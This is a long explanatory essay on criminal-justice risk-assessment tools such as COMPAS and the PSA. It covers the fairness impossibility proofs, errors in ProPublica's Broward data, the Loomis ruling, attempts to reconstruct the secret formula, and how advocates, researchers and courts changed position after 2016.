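Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more often rated high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more often rated low risk. A score can meet Northpointe's standard and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

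The proof starts with calibration, which implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, x must equal both 1 − y and two-thirds of 1 − y, which is possible only if 1 − y is zero. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

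If the base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups and the conditions no longer conflict, though a particular score could still fail to meet them. Giving everybody the same score, for example, would meet the conditions but be useless.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. In Broward County, the base rates differed by 12 percentage points, and the score was wrong about a third of the time.

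The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to people. A judge who privately estimates each defendant's risk faces the same conflict, though nobody has tabulated the judge's errors. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presents the proofs as the most far-reaching critique of such algorithms so far. "Bias" in that headline means unequal error rates, but by the same proofs, a tool or judge with equal error rates would be "biased" in Northpointe's sense.

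### What was wrong with ProPublica's data

Researchers on every side of the dispute used ProPublica's file, but for three years none reported that it contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the problem by plotting the dates when people received their scores.

The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored before April 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica applied that limit to people with no new arrest but not to people who had one. For example, someone scored in September 2014 stayed in the data if they were rearrested by Christmas but was dropped if they had no new arrest on record. Removing the 998 rearrested people who were scored too late for a two-year follow-up lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

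| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rate depends only on people without a new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had almost the same mix of labels as the others.

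The correction does more damage to the defence of COMPAS. In the corrected data, a higher-risk label was slightly more likely to be wrong than right for white defendants. The gap in predictive parity grows from four percentage points to six, and the label is still right more often for Black defendants. Barenstein points out that Northpointe and Flores et al. had both used the faulty file without noticing the problem, so some of their figures were also wrong. The base rates still differ widely, so the two kinds of fairness still conflict.

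ProPublica also left the 756 people with the highest ID numbers out of the file, for no apparent reason. An arrest in another state may not have appeared in the records, so it is unclear what happened to people who moved away. Problems like these could shift the rates a little, but it's hard to see how they would produce a false positive rate for one group almost double that for the other. The file remains in use, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a 2026 law paper, cites it.

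The data record arrests, which can overstate or understate a group's offending. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people listed as "not rearrested" may well have reoffended. If heavier policing accounts for part of the gap in base rates, a label that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe could settle this with the Broward records.

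### Someone has to choose

The 2016 dispute showed that "equally accurate for different groups" has at least two meanings, and that a tool that is neutral in one sense cannot be neutral in the other unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Neither more data nor a better formula removes the conflict if the tool still makes mistakes, so someone has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

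Defenders of predictive parity argue that without it, the same label means different things for different people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants to even out the errors would violate equal treatment. A judge who knew about the adjustment would also have a reason to undo it by taking race into account.

The case for equal error rates concerns who is harmed by the tool's mistakes. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped to develop this definition of fairness, told ProPublica that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal error rates under a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a higher-risk label means 30 days in jail and a low-risk label means none. With Broward's error rates, Black defendants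 who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, compared with 7 for white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the label led to a treatment programme instead, the same error rates would mean more help for Black defendants.

Chouldechova also tried reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. ProPublica reported that the share of higher-risk labels that proved right stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. It rose because fewer Black defendants got the label. If both error rates matched those for white defendants, about 384 fewer Black defendants in ProPublica's file would have been wrongly labeled higher-risk, but about 375 more who did reoffend would have been labeled low-risk. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Chouldechova told ProPublica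 that to get equal outcomes, "you would have to treat people differently".

Courts could also keep the label and change what happens to the people who get it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts could replace money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily. This could reduce the harm each error does, even though the equation still limits how errors can be distributed across groups.

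ProPublica did not show how much COMPAS's errors had harmed anyone in Broward County. People with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bail. The judge who handled most of the release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years".

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommended no definition of fairness, but a county that uses the scores has adopted one, even if no one there has thought about it. In 2008, Broward's sheriff decided to use COMPAS as an alternative to building another jail. An official in the sheriff's office said the county chose it over other tools because it was easy to use and produced simple charts. After the investigation and the proofs, county officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

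## How much of the problem was secrecy?

ProPublica and its critics could count COMPAS's errors without seeing its formula, because they needed only the scores and the arrest records. But they could not find out why a particular person got a particular score. This is the basis of the black-box critique, the objection that a tool nobody can inspect or contest hides bias or error behind a number.

The critique combines the complaints that the formula is a trade secret, that the model is too complex to understand, and that defendants cannot contest their scores. These problems don't always occur together, since a very simple formula can be secret and a published one can be too complicated for a judge to follow.

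### Eric Loomis's sentence

All three complaints bear on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea deal allowed the judge to consider the dropped charges.

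The background report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to a total of 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

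Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled for a man whose death sentence rested partly on a report that his lawyers never saw. Loomis said his case was similar because he could see his scores but not how Northpointe had calculated them from his answers. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

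The court ruled against Loomis unanimously in July 2016. It pointed out that he had the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any mistakes or argue that other facts made the score wrong. This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about hidden inputs, but Loomis was complaining that the weights were hidden. Without the weights, a defendant who finds a wrong answer can't tell how much it changed the score.

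The dispute over how COMPAS used sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the tool. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, without establishing which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her dissent. The brief might not have revealed the weights, but the court was partly responsible for how little it knew.

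Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has withheld how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores, on the grounds that this is proprietary.
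- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

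If Northpointe published the formula tomorrow, only the first warning would become unnecessary.

Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", which is hard to reconcile with what he said at sentencing. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an announcement by Northpointe (now equivant), presented the decision as approval of COMPAS in sentencing. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' rights.

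### Reconstructing the formula

Since Northpointe would not publish the formula, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to infer parts of it from ProPublica's Broward County data and additional court records. (Arnold Ventures, which funds the PSA, paid for some of this work.)

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as an equation in which age has a fixed weight. If the equation is right, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age. Someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. These minimum scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

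The researchers estimate that the violence score falls more slowly as people get older. Each year lowers it by about 0.205 points up to age 22, by 0.070 from then until 35, and by only 0.026 after 48. One year at age 20 therefore lowers the score about as much as eight years from age 50. The method assumes that at nearly every age the data include someone with the lowest possible answers on everything else. The researchers could not check this for the questions about work, education and drugs.

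Northpointe's response makes the main finding more credible. According to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), the company called the equation "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, but it didn't say that the relationship with age was linear.

ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than similar white defendants, but it adjusted for age using only three bands. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so Black defendants were probably younger within some bands. If the score falls steeply with age among young adults, an effect of age could appear in the estimate as an effect of race.

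Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores, then tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. In their most accurate models, adding race reduced the typical error by about 3% for the general score and 2% for the violence score. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This is a good reason to distrust the 45% figure, but it doesn't change the false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated without any assumption about age. Rudin and colleagues argue that those rates are poor evidence of bias too. They tested a rule that predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, and its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. The gap for COMPAS is 22 points, but they cite earlier work in which a simple rule using age and past offences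 was just as unequal as COMPAS. So an open formula can produce the same disparity. Whether the disparity is acceptable is a separate question, because an explanation based on age may not matter to defendants wrongly labelled high risk.

The researchers also misread part of COMPAS. They first found that its scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but Northpointe replied that they had counted charges, while the formula uses arrests. When they switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer. Their mistake, if anything, supports their argument for publishing the formula.

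### Why input errors matter

Rudin and colleagues worry more about typing errors than about the shape of the age curve. The full COMPAS questionnaire has up to 137 items. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, about three-quarters of forms would have at least one error, and the average would be 1.4. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they suggest that this rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form. The violence score uses at most 26 of the items, so about 23% of people would have an error that could affect it, which is still a lot of people.

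Glenn Rodríguez noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. Because the weights were secret, he could not show that the mistake had changed his score and could not get the decision reversed.

Dana, the invented shoplifter, missed one recent hearing. If a clerk mistakenly recorded two, her PSA total for failure to appear would be 6 points instead of 4. Her lawyer could show the error in a few minutes with the published scoresheet.

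Errors can also make people look safer than they are. In the Broward data, Rudin and colleagues found a man with the lowest possible violence score despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong information or left some out, though they cannot confirm this without the formula.

Publishing a formula doesn't prevent these mistakes. In California, someone entered too short a criminal history into a simple scoring system, and a court released a man who was then accused of murdering a bystander. If someone checks the score, a published formula makes an error easier to find and its effect easier to prove.

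### What complexity added

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used the Broward data to test whether a long questionnaire and a secret formula predict better than anything simpler, which would be one defence of using them. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

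Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that a formula using only age and the number of past convictions was right 67% of the time, which led Farid to ask what exactly software like COMPAS was doing.

Northpointe replied in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs, though it may have counted a group of related questions as one. Most of the 137 items instead assess what help a person needs. The company also suspected that the researchers had tested their two-factor formula on the same cases they used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. But a formula with two factors has little room for that kind of error. If COMPAS really has only six inputs, it is hard to understand mainly because Northpointe won't publish it, so the complaint about complexity is mostly a complaint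 about secrecy.

The comparison with untrained people is less reliable. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the participants saw only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges get a lot of irrelevant information and rarely find out what happened. Even with these advantages, the participants did slightly worse than COMPAS, and the difference was statistically significant.

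Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, then varied the conditions. Their results for Broward County include a regression model that used the same few facts the participants saw:

| Share of predictions that were right | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| People, told the result each time | 64% | 83% |
| People, not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
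| Simple regression model | 68% | 89% |

Only 11% of the defendants in the violent-crime sample were rearrested for violence, so predicting that nobody would be is also right 89% of the time. People without feedback did much worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, although the researchers had told them how rare violent rearrests were. Dressel and Farid's finding about people therefore seems to depend on unusually favourable conditions. Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study disputed the new results. But the simple model matched or beat COMPAS in both samples, so Northpointe still had no evidence that its secret formula improved accuracy.

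### An open tool met similar opposition

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main problem, because the PSA also met opposition even though it is more open than COMPAS. It has nine factors and public weights, so anyone with a defendant's record can check the arithmetic. The Leadership Conference's objections to pretrial tools still cover it. In 2019 a group of academics argued that courts should stop using pretrial tools altogether. Rudin and colleagues describe the group's reasons as mainly about fairness and data quality, but they disagreed with its conclusion, arguing that a judge deciding without data is also a black box and is less consistent.

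Publishing the weights doesn't address those concerns. Dana's scoresheet still doesn't show whether heavy policing led to her pending charge, or why she missed her hearing. Chouldechova warned in her comment on the COMPAS reconstruction that bias from unrepresentative data "may be no easier to detect" in a simple model. When base rates differ between groups, a published tool also involves the same conflict between kinds of fairness as a secret one.

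The comparison is imperfect because the Arnold Foundation at first kept the PSA's formula under nondisclosure agreements, and some of the hostility to the PSA may have spread from COMPAS. Secrecy could have started a loss of trust that later openness couldn't repair. Still, the PSA shows that publishing a formula isn't enough to win critics over.

Many people who work in pretrial services think critics have unfairly lumped the tools together. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) recommends "transparent, not-for-profit, and locally validated" tools. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) leaves ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS out of its review of the evidence, partly because COMPAS is proprietary and partly because NAPSA thinks the analysis was wrong. NAPSA complains that accusations have continued anyway, mostly from "special interest groups and the bail bond industry".

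NAPSA lists 17 studies of pretrial tools, 16 of which tested for racial bias or disparities. By its count, 12 found none. Of the eight PSA studies that looked at race, only San Francisco's found a problem. There, the relationship between score and outcome differed by race for missed hearings and for the violence flag. NAPSA says no published validation study has called for a court to abandon a tool because of bias.

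NAPSA's count is useful evidence against the claim that every risk score is racially biased, but it is generous. It lists the 2020 Kentucky study as finding no racial bias or disparities, although the scores for missed court dates there worked differently for Black and white defendants. NAPSA also defines bias as labelling a group higher or lower risk than its actual outcomes justify, which does not cover false positive rates. COMPAS comes fairly close to passing that test in Broward County, where its higher-risk label was right somewhat more often for Black defendants than for white ones. NAPSA's case for treating COMPAS differently therefore depends more on COMPAS's secrecy than on proof that the open tools are fairer.

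## Who changed position after 2016, and did courts stop using the tools?

NAPSA wanted critics to judge open pretrial tools separately from COMPAS. Most of the organisations that turned against risk assessment after 2016 didn't make that distinction, and some had promoted the open tools. They changed position at different times, and several did not reject the tools outright.

### Defence lawyers and civil rights groups

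Some defence lawyers' organisations still supported risk scores almost a year after *Machine Bias* was published. On 10 May 2017, five national organisations, including the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the National Association for Public Defense, endorsed validated tools with a list of safeguards. They wanted to end money bail, which keeps people in jail because they cannot pay, and thought the tools had helped some places do that.

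Their revised *Joint Statement* (March 2019) explains that critics had since raised "many thoughtful concerns" that the tools could worsen racial disparities, and that some local defenders believed they could win fairer reforms without the tools. The five organisations did not call for abolition, but they narrowed their general endorsement. They now supported a validated tool only where local defence lawyers and affected communities expected it to reduce unnecessary detention and racial bias. They still held that developers should avoid interview questions about jobs or housing, that defendants should have a lawyer at any hearing that uses a score, and that courts should never use a score to justify detention.

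Some local defenders had already gone further. In July 2018, 119 organisations, including Brooklyn Defender Services and the Defender Association of Philadelphia, signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' statement of concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had recommended the tools in 2011, also signed. But Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) noted that not every group working against money bail thought the tools were the wrong approach.

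The signers argued that biased policing makes Black and Latino people look riskier in the data, so replacing money bail with a score would carry over the old disparities. They also objected to the authority a score confers, calling it "a misleading and undeserved imprimatur of impartiality". They wrote that how much risk justifies detention is a political question, and that a label such as "high risk" hides the fact that someone has decided it.

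The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which had paid bail for 3,000 New Yorkers, signed the Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. In it, the fund reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of its clients as moderate to high risk and had not recommended releasing them, yet 95% of its clients came to every court date. If both figures describe the same people, at least 94% of the clients rated moderate to high risk never missed a hearing. The fund's clients may not be typical of New York defendants, so this doesn't measure how well the tool worked across the city, but it makes the fund's loss of trust in the ratings understandable.

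In 2018, the largest coalition against the tools wanted courts to release most people without using one, but as a second-best option it set out six principles for courts that kept a tool. Under these principles, a tool should never recommend detention, and it should report a person's chance of success rather than failure. Independent experts should revalidate it regularly, and defence lawyers should be able to inspect and challenge each score. The coalition also suggested "corrective weights" to offset the effects of over-policing. If an independent audit found that a tool had not reduced the number of people in jail, the court should stop using it until someone had recalibrated it.

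*Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019) describes a growing number of advocates who, by the end of 2019, thought the tools should have no role before trial. This view had taken shape over about three years. The advocates instead proposed simple rules that would release most people automatically. Most of the rest would get a careful hearing about release conditions, and only a small group would be eligible for detention, after a further hearing with stronger protections.

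Robinson and Koepke objected partly because they feared that reformers would spend their money and political support on installing tools that might themselves need reform a few years later. This argument holds even if a tool is moderately useful, provided that something else would have done more good. They also thought the evidence was too thin to show whether the tools generally reduced jailing or racial disparities.

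### From repairing bias to rejecting prediction

Academic critics changed their argument over the same period, and in a few cases the same people made both the earlier and the later argument. In November 2017 eleven Harvard and MIT researchers wrote to the Massachusetts legislature about a bill that would have required a pretrial tool. In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017), they accepted that such tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system" and might sometimes improve on existing practice. They mostly asked for better engineering and oversight: explicit fairness criteria, rules for inputs that stand in for race, local validation, and access to data for outside researchers.

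On 30 June 2019 a group of academics sent a much harsher statement to an Illinois court commission. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* concludes that the problems "cannot be resolved" and recommends other reforms. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 27 researchers signed it. At least four of them, Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Joichi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, had signed the Massachusetts letter less than two years earlier.

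*Interventions over Predictions* (2018), which the same four published with Madars Virza between the two letters, helps explain the change. In it, they argue that the debate about bias had skipped the more basic question of what the scores are for. Regression finds facts that correlate with an outcome, whether or not they cause it. That is enough to rank people by risk, but a court can't learn from it how to lower anyone's risk. For example, the judge can't tell from Dana's score whether a text message, a bus ticket or a babysitter would get her to court.

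Barabas and colleagues wanted researchers to use the data to look for causes of crime and then test what reduces it. They also worried that predictions could be self-fulfilling. Imprisonment weakens family ties and job prospects, which can make further offending more likely, so a high score that leads to prison may contribute to the offending it predicted.

The Illinois statement combines this worry about purpose with weaker claims about accuracy. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019) points out that 92% of people with the PSA's violence flag were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, and argues that no tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. But by its own figures, 98% of people without the flag also had no violent arrest, so flagged people were about four times as likely to be arrested for violence (8% versus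 2%). The flag does separate a riskier group from a safer one, although it is wrong about most of the people it flags. Whether an 8% chance of such an arrest justifies any restriction on someone's freedom is a question about values.

Their objection to arrest data is harder to answer. They cite research finding that Black Americans were 235% more likely than white Americans to be arrested over marijuana at age 27, despite similar use. To correct for this, a developer would need to know how much crime each group actually commits, but the records that might reveal it come from the same police.

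The law professor Sandra Mayson took the argument further in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), but reached a different conclusion. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so any prediction made in a racially unequal society will reproduce the inequality, whether it comes from a judge or a formula. Mayson therefore thought that critics' three main remedies would fail. Deleting inputs that correlate with race doesn't help if the outcome itself is unequal. Adjusting the scores makes them match a guess about the true rates. And abandoning algorithms gives up "the precise mirror for the cloudy one", because courts go back to relying on judges' predictions.

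Mayson proposed that courts predict only serious crime, and only where the data represent it fairly. If no such data exist, courts have no sound basis for restricting anyone's liberty on a prediction, with or without a tool. Where the data are good enough, courts should respond to high risk with support wherever possible. The proposal is in some ways more radical than the Illinois statement, since it would also stop judges from acting on many of their own predictions. But it still allows algorithms, which could identify the people who most need help.

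*The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green 2020) rejected the tools as a route to reform. Supporters had promised that the tools would make decisions objective and reduce jail populations. Green, a Harvard researcher, replied that they only move human discretion to less visible places, such as the choice of outcome to predict, the answers on a form, the thresholds and the recommendations. In New Jersey, police rearrested several people whom courts had released on certain gun charges. The attorney general's office then pressed the courts to have the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. The courts soon extended the rule to more offences. A system meant to release more people could thus become stricter without any change in its statistical predictions.

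A score cannot satisfy every kind of fairness when base rates differ. Green also took the proof of this to show that applying the same rule to everyone cannot produce real equality between groups with unequal histories. That goes beyond the mathematics, which concerns error rates and does not explain why the base rates differ. His standard for reform is demanding, because he judges a policy by whether it helps to make prisons unnecessary in the long run. Someone who only wants fewer people in jail awaiting trial could accept everything he writes about discretion and still keep the tool, with tighter rules about who may change it.

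These critics agreed that fixing the formula would not be enough, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Others still wanted the tools repaired. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, from a consortium of technology companies and non-profit groups, lists ten requirements that courts should address before any further use of the tools, and calls them largely unmet. In principle the report calls for repair, but a court that followed it literally would have to stop using its tool until it had addressed the requirements.

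### The Pretrial Justice Institute reverses itself

The Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI), a reform organisation, spent years encouraging courts to adopt the tools. It argued that a transparent, consistent tool would lower jail populations, reduce racial disparities and keep communities safer. On 7 February 2020 it reversed its position, announcing that the tools could "no longer be a part of our solution".

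In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), PJI gives two main reasons for changing its position. First, the tools rely on data that reflect structural racism, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", so the objection covers published formulas too. Second, some places that followed PJI's advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. Where reform had worked, PJI now credited officials' commitment to jailing fewer people. "We made a mistake," PJI wrote, admitting that it had heard the objections about three years earlier without really listening, and that it had left people with direct experience of jail out of its planning.

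The change in PJI's policy was smaller than this language suggests. PJI had always opposed using scores to decide whether to detain someone. It now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. In practice, however, 73% of the counties with a tool in PJI's 2019 survey reported using it to decide between release and detention.

That figure appears in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a longer PJI paper from November 2020 that sets out the technical case. PJI argues that the tools predict the wrong thing. They count every missed hearing, whatever the reason, but only 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. The PSA's accuracy in predicting missed hearings would also be considered poor in many disciplines.

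PJI also shows that risk labels mean different things in different tools. In the highest category of Ohio's tool, 29% of people either missed court or had a new arrest. In the highest category of Colorado's, 49% missed court, and 42% failed on a separate measure of public safety. California's counties used at least four national tools as well as several of their own, so two people with the same record could get different treatment a few miles apart. No research had shown that any particular condition of release suits people with a particular score, so a court might order monitoring because of a high score without evidence that monitoring would help.

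This last point seems to me the most damaging for everyday use, because it would apply even to an accurate and unbiased tool. But PJI wrote that its new position came "first and foremost" from a stronger commitment to racial equity and a belief that the tools could not deal with bias in the system. The technical problems were secondary, so better accuracy alone would probably not have regained its support.

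### The supporters' reply

On 13 February 2020, six days after PJI's announcement, NAPSA took the opposite position, announcing that its new national standards would recommend pretrial risk assessment. It cited more than two decades of research and the experience of Washington, D.C., Kentucky and New Jersey, and argued that scores could help officials find and discuss bias in their own bail decisions. NAPSA has kept that position since. In its list of publications, it describes the 2024 standards as strengthening its support for validated assessments, and the list includes a 2026 update of its review of research on bias.

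Still, the two organisations agree on more than their announcements suggest. In its 2024 review, NAPSA also says that courts should never use the tools to keep people in jail or to impose sweeping conditions such as electronic monitoring. They disagree about whether courts can be trusted to stay within those limits and, if so, whether the scores are worth having.

Several researchers thought the critics had got basic facts wrong. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* (Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin, 2019) answered the Illinois statement within three weeks. The signers had written that most tools were proprietary, but most pretrial tools publish their items and scoring rules. The replies on prediction were also reasonable. A tool is meant to rank people by risk, so it can be useful even if nobody in the top group is more likely than not to commit a violent crime. A judge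 without a tool still sees the defendant's criminal record and race.

Their objection that most tools, including the PSA, do not rely on arrest records is weaker than their other corrections. The PSA uses convictions rather than past arrests, but it also counts pending charges, and its scale for new crime predicts arrests. Desmarais and colleagues replied that researchers could test the tools against other measures, but this would not remove the influence of arrests on a formula designed to predict them.

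After PJI reversed its position, Sarah Desmarais, John Monahan and James Austin wrote it an open letter, which they developed into *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022). They argue that the critics' concerns lack scientific support. They say the tools predict new crime with good accuracy across racial groups, and can help reduce detention for both white people and people of colour when courts use the results. The trials test whether courts do use them, and what happens when they do.

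Nineteen scholars endorsed the letter. Two of them were not disinterested, since Matthew DeMichele had tested the PSA and Christopher Lowenkamp had helped develop it. But the signers also included Cynthia Rudin, who had attacked the secrecy of COMPAS, and Mayson, who had argued that prediction itself is the problem. Some other researchers gave comments but chose not to endorse the letter. The experts had split, and nobody has shown which side was larger.

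The two sides often described similar numbers differently. PJI called the tools' predictions "very weak guesses", while Desmarais and colleagues called their accuracy good. A score that ranks a random pair of defendants correctly about 65% of the time is weak if we want to be certain before locking somebody up. It looks better when compared with the predictions of a judge who has a few minutes for each case.

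Supporters did change their terminology. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which maintains the PSA, now prefers the term "release assessment" because the word "risk" may stigmatise people and lead others to see them as dangerous, as it explains in *Conducting Anti-Racist Research on Pretrial Release Assessments* (2024). NAPSA's latest standards refer to "outcome assessments". In 2018, the civil rights coalition had similarly asked for tools to report the chance of success. Renaming the assessments doesn't change anyone's score, but by doing so supporters conceded that the old name was not neutral.

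### What the public thought

Professional and advocacy groups left dated records of when they changed position. For the public, the main evidence is a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults. In that survey, 58% thought computer programs would always reflect their designers' biases, while 40% thought programs could make decisions free from human bias. When Pew described a program that scores people up for parole by comparing them with people convicted in the past, 56% called its use unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable.

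About half of respondents thought the parole score would be fair, a larger share than for any of the other three programs in the survey, which evaluated consumers or job applicants. Black respondents were more likely to think the parole score would be unfair to the people it scored (61%) than white (49%) or Hispanic (38%) respondents.

Among those who found the parole score unacceptable, 26% said that every person or situation is different, and 25% said that people can change or that the program might have poor information. Only 9% of this group, or about 5% of all adults surveyed, mentioned unfair bias or profiling. Two years after *Machine Bias*, most objections were closer to Eric Loomis's complaint that a score describes a group and not him. But about one in ten of those who accepted the program thought it would be fairer than the current system.

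People may also react differently to a label than to the probability behind it. Robinson and Koepke cite another Pew survey that gave Americans the chances of success. Two-thirds or more supported releasing people whom the tools often label moderate or high risk.

Advocates and some experts changed position, but none of this shows that public trust fell. We have only a single survey from 2018, and to measure a fall we would need answers to a comparable question from before 2016. Americans may have lost faith in risk scores after the COMPAS dispute, or about half of them may have disliked the idea all along.

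### What courts did

The tools were spreading quickly when the criticism began. Green reports that 25% of Americans lived somewhere with a pretrial tool in 2017, up from 10% four years earlier. In its 2019 survey, PJI found tools in more than two-thirds of 91 jurisdictions, but it chose only some of them at random, so the share may not hold nationally.

The most detailed count came from two opponents of the tools, MediaJustice and the Media Mobilizing Project, which signed the 2018 statement. They built a database with information from 46 states and Washington, D.C. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* puts the total at more than 1,000 counties, about a third of those in the country. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, on the database's website, Mapping Pretrial Injustice, shows that places adopted the tools at very different times.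 Baltimore had used some version of its tool since 1966, while North Dakota was still choosing sites for a pilot in October 2019, months after the Illinois statement.

Alaska's legislature repealed much of the state's bail reform in 2019, and Utah's repealed its own in 2021, a year after passing it. Those laws covered much more than scoring, so their repeal doesn't show whether judges stopped seeing scores. In 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, but the state's courts kept testing tools in pilot counties. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* lists validation studies for four tools and marks the counties that switched to a different one.

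Idaho regulated the tools instead of banning them. In Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias*, State Representative Greg Chaney said the vast majority of the state's counties were already using one to help with overcrowded jails when legislators took up the question. A 2019 law opened the tools' data and formulas to public inspection, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the objections of people who reject prediction.

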